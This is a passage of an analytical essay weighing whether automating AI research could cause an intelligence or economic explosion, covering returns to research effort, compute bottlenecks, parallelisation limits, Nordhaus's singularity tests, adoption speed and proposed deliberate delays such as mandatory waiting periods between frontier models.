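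Ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. That is only about four doublings of research effort, while transistor counts doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, which implies an r of roughly 5. Progress in chip design still didn't explode, because better chips did not do the work of chip designers.

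The estimates for AI rest on weak data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one study found that software progress cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, while another estimate, which covered all stages of development, found that it fell to a tenth. If research effort tripled each year, these figures would give an r of 1 and about 2.1. The growth in research effort, which is the denominator of r, is also doubtful. Most of the estimates count staff, but companies also used far more computing for research, which may have produced some of the progress credited to people.

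Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to see how much this uncertainty matters. An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do to grow fast enough, which happened in 49% of the simulations. He doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges he drew from to span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

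Efficiency was the tighter constraint 80% of the time in these simulations, but that result seems less secure than it looks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. By his figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. That estimate would be too optimistic if the last tasks to need people are hard for some reason other than length. Choosing which problem to work on, for example, may take only an afternoon but still be hard to automate.

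Cunningham and colleagues use a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The leading Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, and by the end of that period Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough for progress to sustain itself.

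That may no longer be true, because reported productivity in Anthropic's later Slack polls doubled within a few months, to twelvefold. To meet the threshold of 15% a point, productivity would have to double within five points. Anthropic's models probably gained more than five points between the two polls, so even these very high self-reports don't clearly reach the threshold. They do suggest that the 9% average is a poor guide to late 2026, since it includes a period when AI was barely useful for research.

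### Whether chips would hold up the researchers

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. If an idea can be tested only by training a large model, a company with a thousand times as many of these researchers and the same chips may mostly end up with more experiments waiting to run. But more researchers could also think harder about which experiments to run, make them smaller, or find mistakes before running them.

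In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how it would affect research if the number of chips stayed the same, assuming that labour and chips start out equally important.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No extra research | No extra research | No extra research |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
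| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | 330 times |

Below 1, research cannot grow past a certain limit, however many researchers are added. At exactly 1, it keeps growing as researchers are added, but only with the square root of their number, as in Cotra's formula for the speed-up at Anthropic.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies had bought. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying a lot more computing for each researcher, that would suggest computing can replace researchers. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would easily be high enough to allow an explosion.

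They then assumed that researchers need a given number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, rather than a given amount of computing. Those models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, the elasticity was −0.10, which can't be distinguished from zero. If that assumption is right, more researchers would add almost nothing.

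The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it may well have changed as models grew. The headcounts also included staff who did no research.

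In the middle case, an elasticity of 1, Whitfill and Wu's model produces an explosion only if r exceeds 1 divided by the weight of labour in research. If labour and chips matter equally, r has to be above 2, and none of the central estimates in the earlier table is that high. Kwa guessed in July that a company's overall research would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. In a formula like Cotra's, that gives labour a weight of about 55%, so r would have to be above 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is just above 1.8, and the other central estimates are below it.

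Chips could also limit progress at a later stage, when a company uses its new methods to train a model. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many software improvements help large training runs more than small ones. They give an extreme example in which

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training computing) × training computing

If algorithms and computing both start at 10, capability is 100. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, because computing is still 10. If computing also rises tenfold, capability rises to 10,000. Automated researchers could then produce many excellent methods that nobody had enough chips to use. But the evidence may only reflect what researchers were looking for. They expected to have more computing every year, so they had little reason to develop methods that got more out of a fixed amount.

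### How many researchers can work at once

Nearly all the models behind these estimates assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress by some proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't hold for very large numbers of researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

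A training run is partly sequential, since each stage uses the results of the one before. More chips let a company do more runs side by side, but don't necessarily make each run shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of an AI can share notes and code much more easily than people can, which could allow a large one-off gain. But they tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

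The outcome depends on how quickly AI companies get better at dividing up research, for example with software that coordinates teams of agents. If this ability improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual calculations hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion could still happen but would take longer. If it improves too slowly, automation would raise the rate of progress without making it keep accelerating. Nobody has measured this properly. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

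That would be a fairly cheap experiment for an AI company. A surprising amount of this debate still depends on figures that companies already have or could easily collect. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask companies to track how they divide their computing and how much of their research budget goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people.

METR did see figures of this kind at Anthropic. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months from computing for training or experiments, from data, or from a shortage of possible software improvements. For the near future, this seems better evidence than purchases made before 2025. However, METR wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also removed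 the analysis from the public report. The analysis covers only a year, and progress could avoid significant bottlenecks for that long even if r were below 1.

Growth may also come in spurts that look like the start of an explosion. Suppose a program spends half its running time on each of two steps, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI makes that step instant, the program becomes only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing models cheaper to run, than with designing new kinds of model. A few quick doublings in the easy parts would therefore be weak evidence of similar progress in the rest.

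### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what a singularity would look like in ordinary economic statistics. He considered two ways that continued improvements in computing could make growth accelerate. On the consumption side, if people spend a larger share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, the fastest-improving part of the economy gradually becomes most of the economy. On the production side, if machines and software can easily replace workers, companies can keep expanding without needing more people.

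Each would produce signs years before growth took off. For example, the share of income going to owners of capital would rise towards 100%, and productivity and wages would grow faster and faster. Nordhaus ran seven tests for such signs, mostly on US data, and only two were positive. Capital's share of income was rising, and computers and software made up a growing part of all capital. He calculated that even if those two trends continued, the singularity would be about a century away. Among the negative results, spending had generally not shifted towards the products whose prices fell fastest, and productivity growth had slowed.

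His data came from before ChatGPT, so we can't use it to judge what current AI is doing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which fits the positive result for information capital. But productivity still looks much as it did. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

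Nordhaus's tests would give useful warning if AI spread gradually. They would give much less warning if AI first sped up research inside a few companies and only later became able to do most other work, because national statistics would hardly change until then. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) includes forecasts of a sign that would be harder to miss, an unprecedented rise in the world's energy use. Its experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and its superforecasters gave 8%.

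### The case for explosive growth

At present, if firms buy more machines without hiring more people, each new machine soon adds less output than the last. An office worker's second computer is worth much less than the first. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, this limit would disappear. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produced 40 cents of goods a year, of which owners reinvested half, while 5 cents' worth of machines wore out. The stock of machines would grow by 15% a year and the economy would double every five years, even without new inventions.

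Trammell and Korinek review economic models of AI and find, as a robust result, that fully automating production would sharply raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the increase but might not be enough to cause it. They find that wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger economy.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether economic growth could reach around 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. They thought it plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, since a growing population of AI workers would produce more output, which would pay for more AI workers and more research. They examined nine objections and judged most unlikely to be decisive. They couldn't dismiss regulation and physical bottlenecks in production, among others, and concluded that nobody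 should be highly confident either way.

Even if r is below 1 and software progress can't sustain the speed-up alone, the wider economy can help, because companies can use the money AI earns to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with the effects that progress in one field of research has on others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, led to a singularity within six years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that such wider loops would take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for AI that improves its own software.

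The loop through revenue is already running. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined yearly revenue rate of about $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of world output. If that rate grew eightfold a year, it would reach the current level of world output in a little over three years. At 3.2-fold growth, it would take six. Either their growth will slow a great deal quite soon, or AI will have to transform the economy enough to sustain it.

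### The slowest essential task

The best-known objection comes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. When machines make one thing very cheap, its share of the economy tends to shrink, and growth comes to depend on whatever is still slow. The usual example is farming, which machines made much more productive, but which is now a tiny part of rich economies and no longer drives their growth. In the same way, AI could make legal documents and software nearly free while growth was still limited by the time it takes to construct buildings, run clinical trials and earn people's trust.

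The strength of this argument depends on how essential the slow tasks are. If an economy needs every task in a fixed proportion and AI does 90% of them at no cost, output can rise at most tenfold, for the same reason as in Eth and Davidson's example of research tasks. That ceiling rules out endless acceleration, but a tenfold rise within 20 years would still mean average growth of about 12% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Over 50 years, average growth would be less than 5% a year, which several countries have managed while catching up with richer ones.

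If people can partly make do without the slow tasks, the limit is much higher. Tadepalli's model applies the same reasoning to AI research. Under his main assumption about how far one task can replace another, the limit at 90% automation would rise from ten times to more than 300 times. Nobody knows how replaceable the last tasks in a whole economy are, so the objection seems to be a much stronger argument against an infinity point than against growth that most people would call explosive. Whether a large gain arrives over 20 years or 50 depends mainly on how fast businesses adopt AI.

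### Why adoption could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the wider economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and changes in how people and organisations work, which happen more slowly than the other two. Factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. At first, owners just replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor, which didn't help much. The large gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which also required new buildings and differently trained staff.

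Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool turned out to miss two thirds of cases. Experiences like this lead to caution and regulation, and a more capable model would still need testing on real patients. So they think even very rapid progress in AI research wouldn't change the economy equally fast.

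Current figures mostly fit this account. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites a Census Bureau estimate that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before, even though the models had become far more capable.

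GDP can miss some of AI's benefit. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and the total was well above what the companies earned from them. AI is therefore worth more to its users than GDP reflects, but this isn't evidence that growth is accelerating.

However, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI that can do a whole job. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could redesign the work, write the software and train the staff. It might also not need the old firms, since new companies could be built around AI from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for AI as a tool that people have to fit into existing organisations, but weaker for AI that could replace those organisations. Hospitals, courts and building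 sites would still face rules and physical limits. An AI company doing research on its own computers faces far fewer, so its work could speed up more than work elsewhere.

### Deliberate delay

People could also choose to slow AI down. On September 12, 2026, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, The Indian Express reports, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed.

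In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because the delay applies to one model at one company, where researchers can keep looking for better methods with the AI they already have.

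Amodei also proposed waiting periods, which could matter more. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and he suggested a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If a new generation takes six months to develop, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by about half. If AI shortened development to two weeks, the same wait would cut the number of generations a year from 26 to fewer than four. A fixed wait therefore slows development much more when progress is already fast. Under Ord's condition on the time each round takes, it would also rule out an infinity point while in force.

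A law like this would need to define "much stronger", or companies could make many small improvements and never trigger the wait. It would also have to cover every company close to the front of the field, including those in other countries.

Local opposition to data centres may cause some delay, even if the opponents have no particular view about intelligence explosions. It helped to stop at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. Fewer data centres would slow the growth of computing and of the revenue that pays for it, but would do much less to slow an intelligence explosion that ran on chips already installed.
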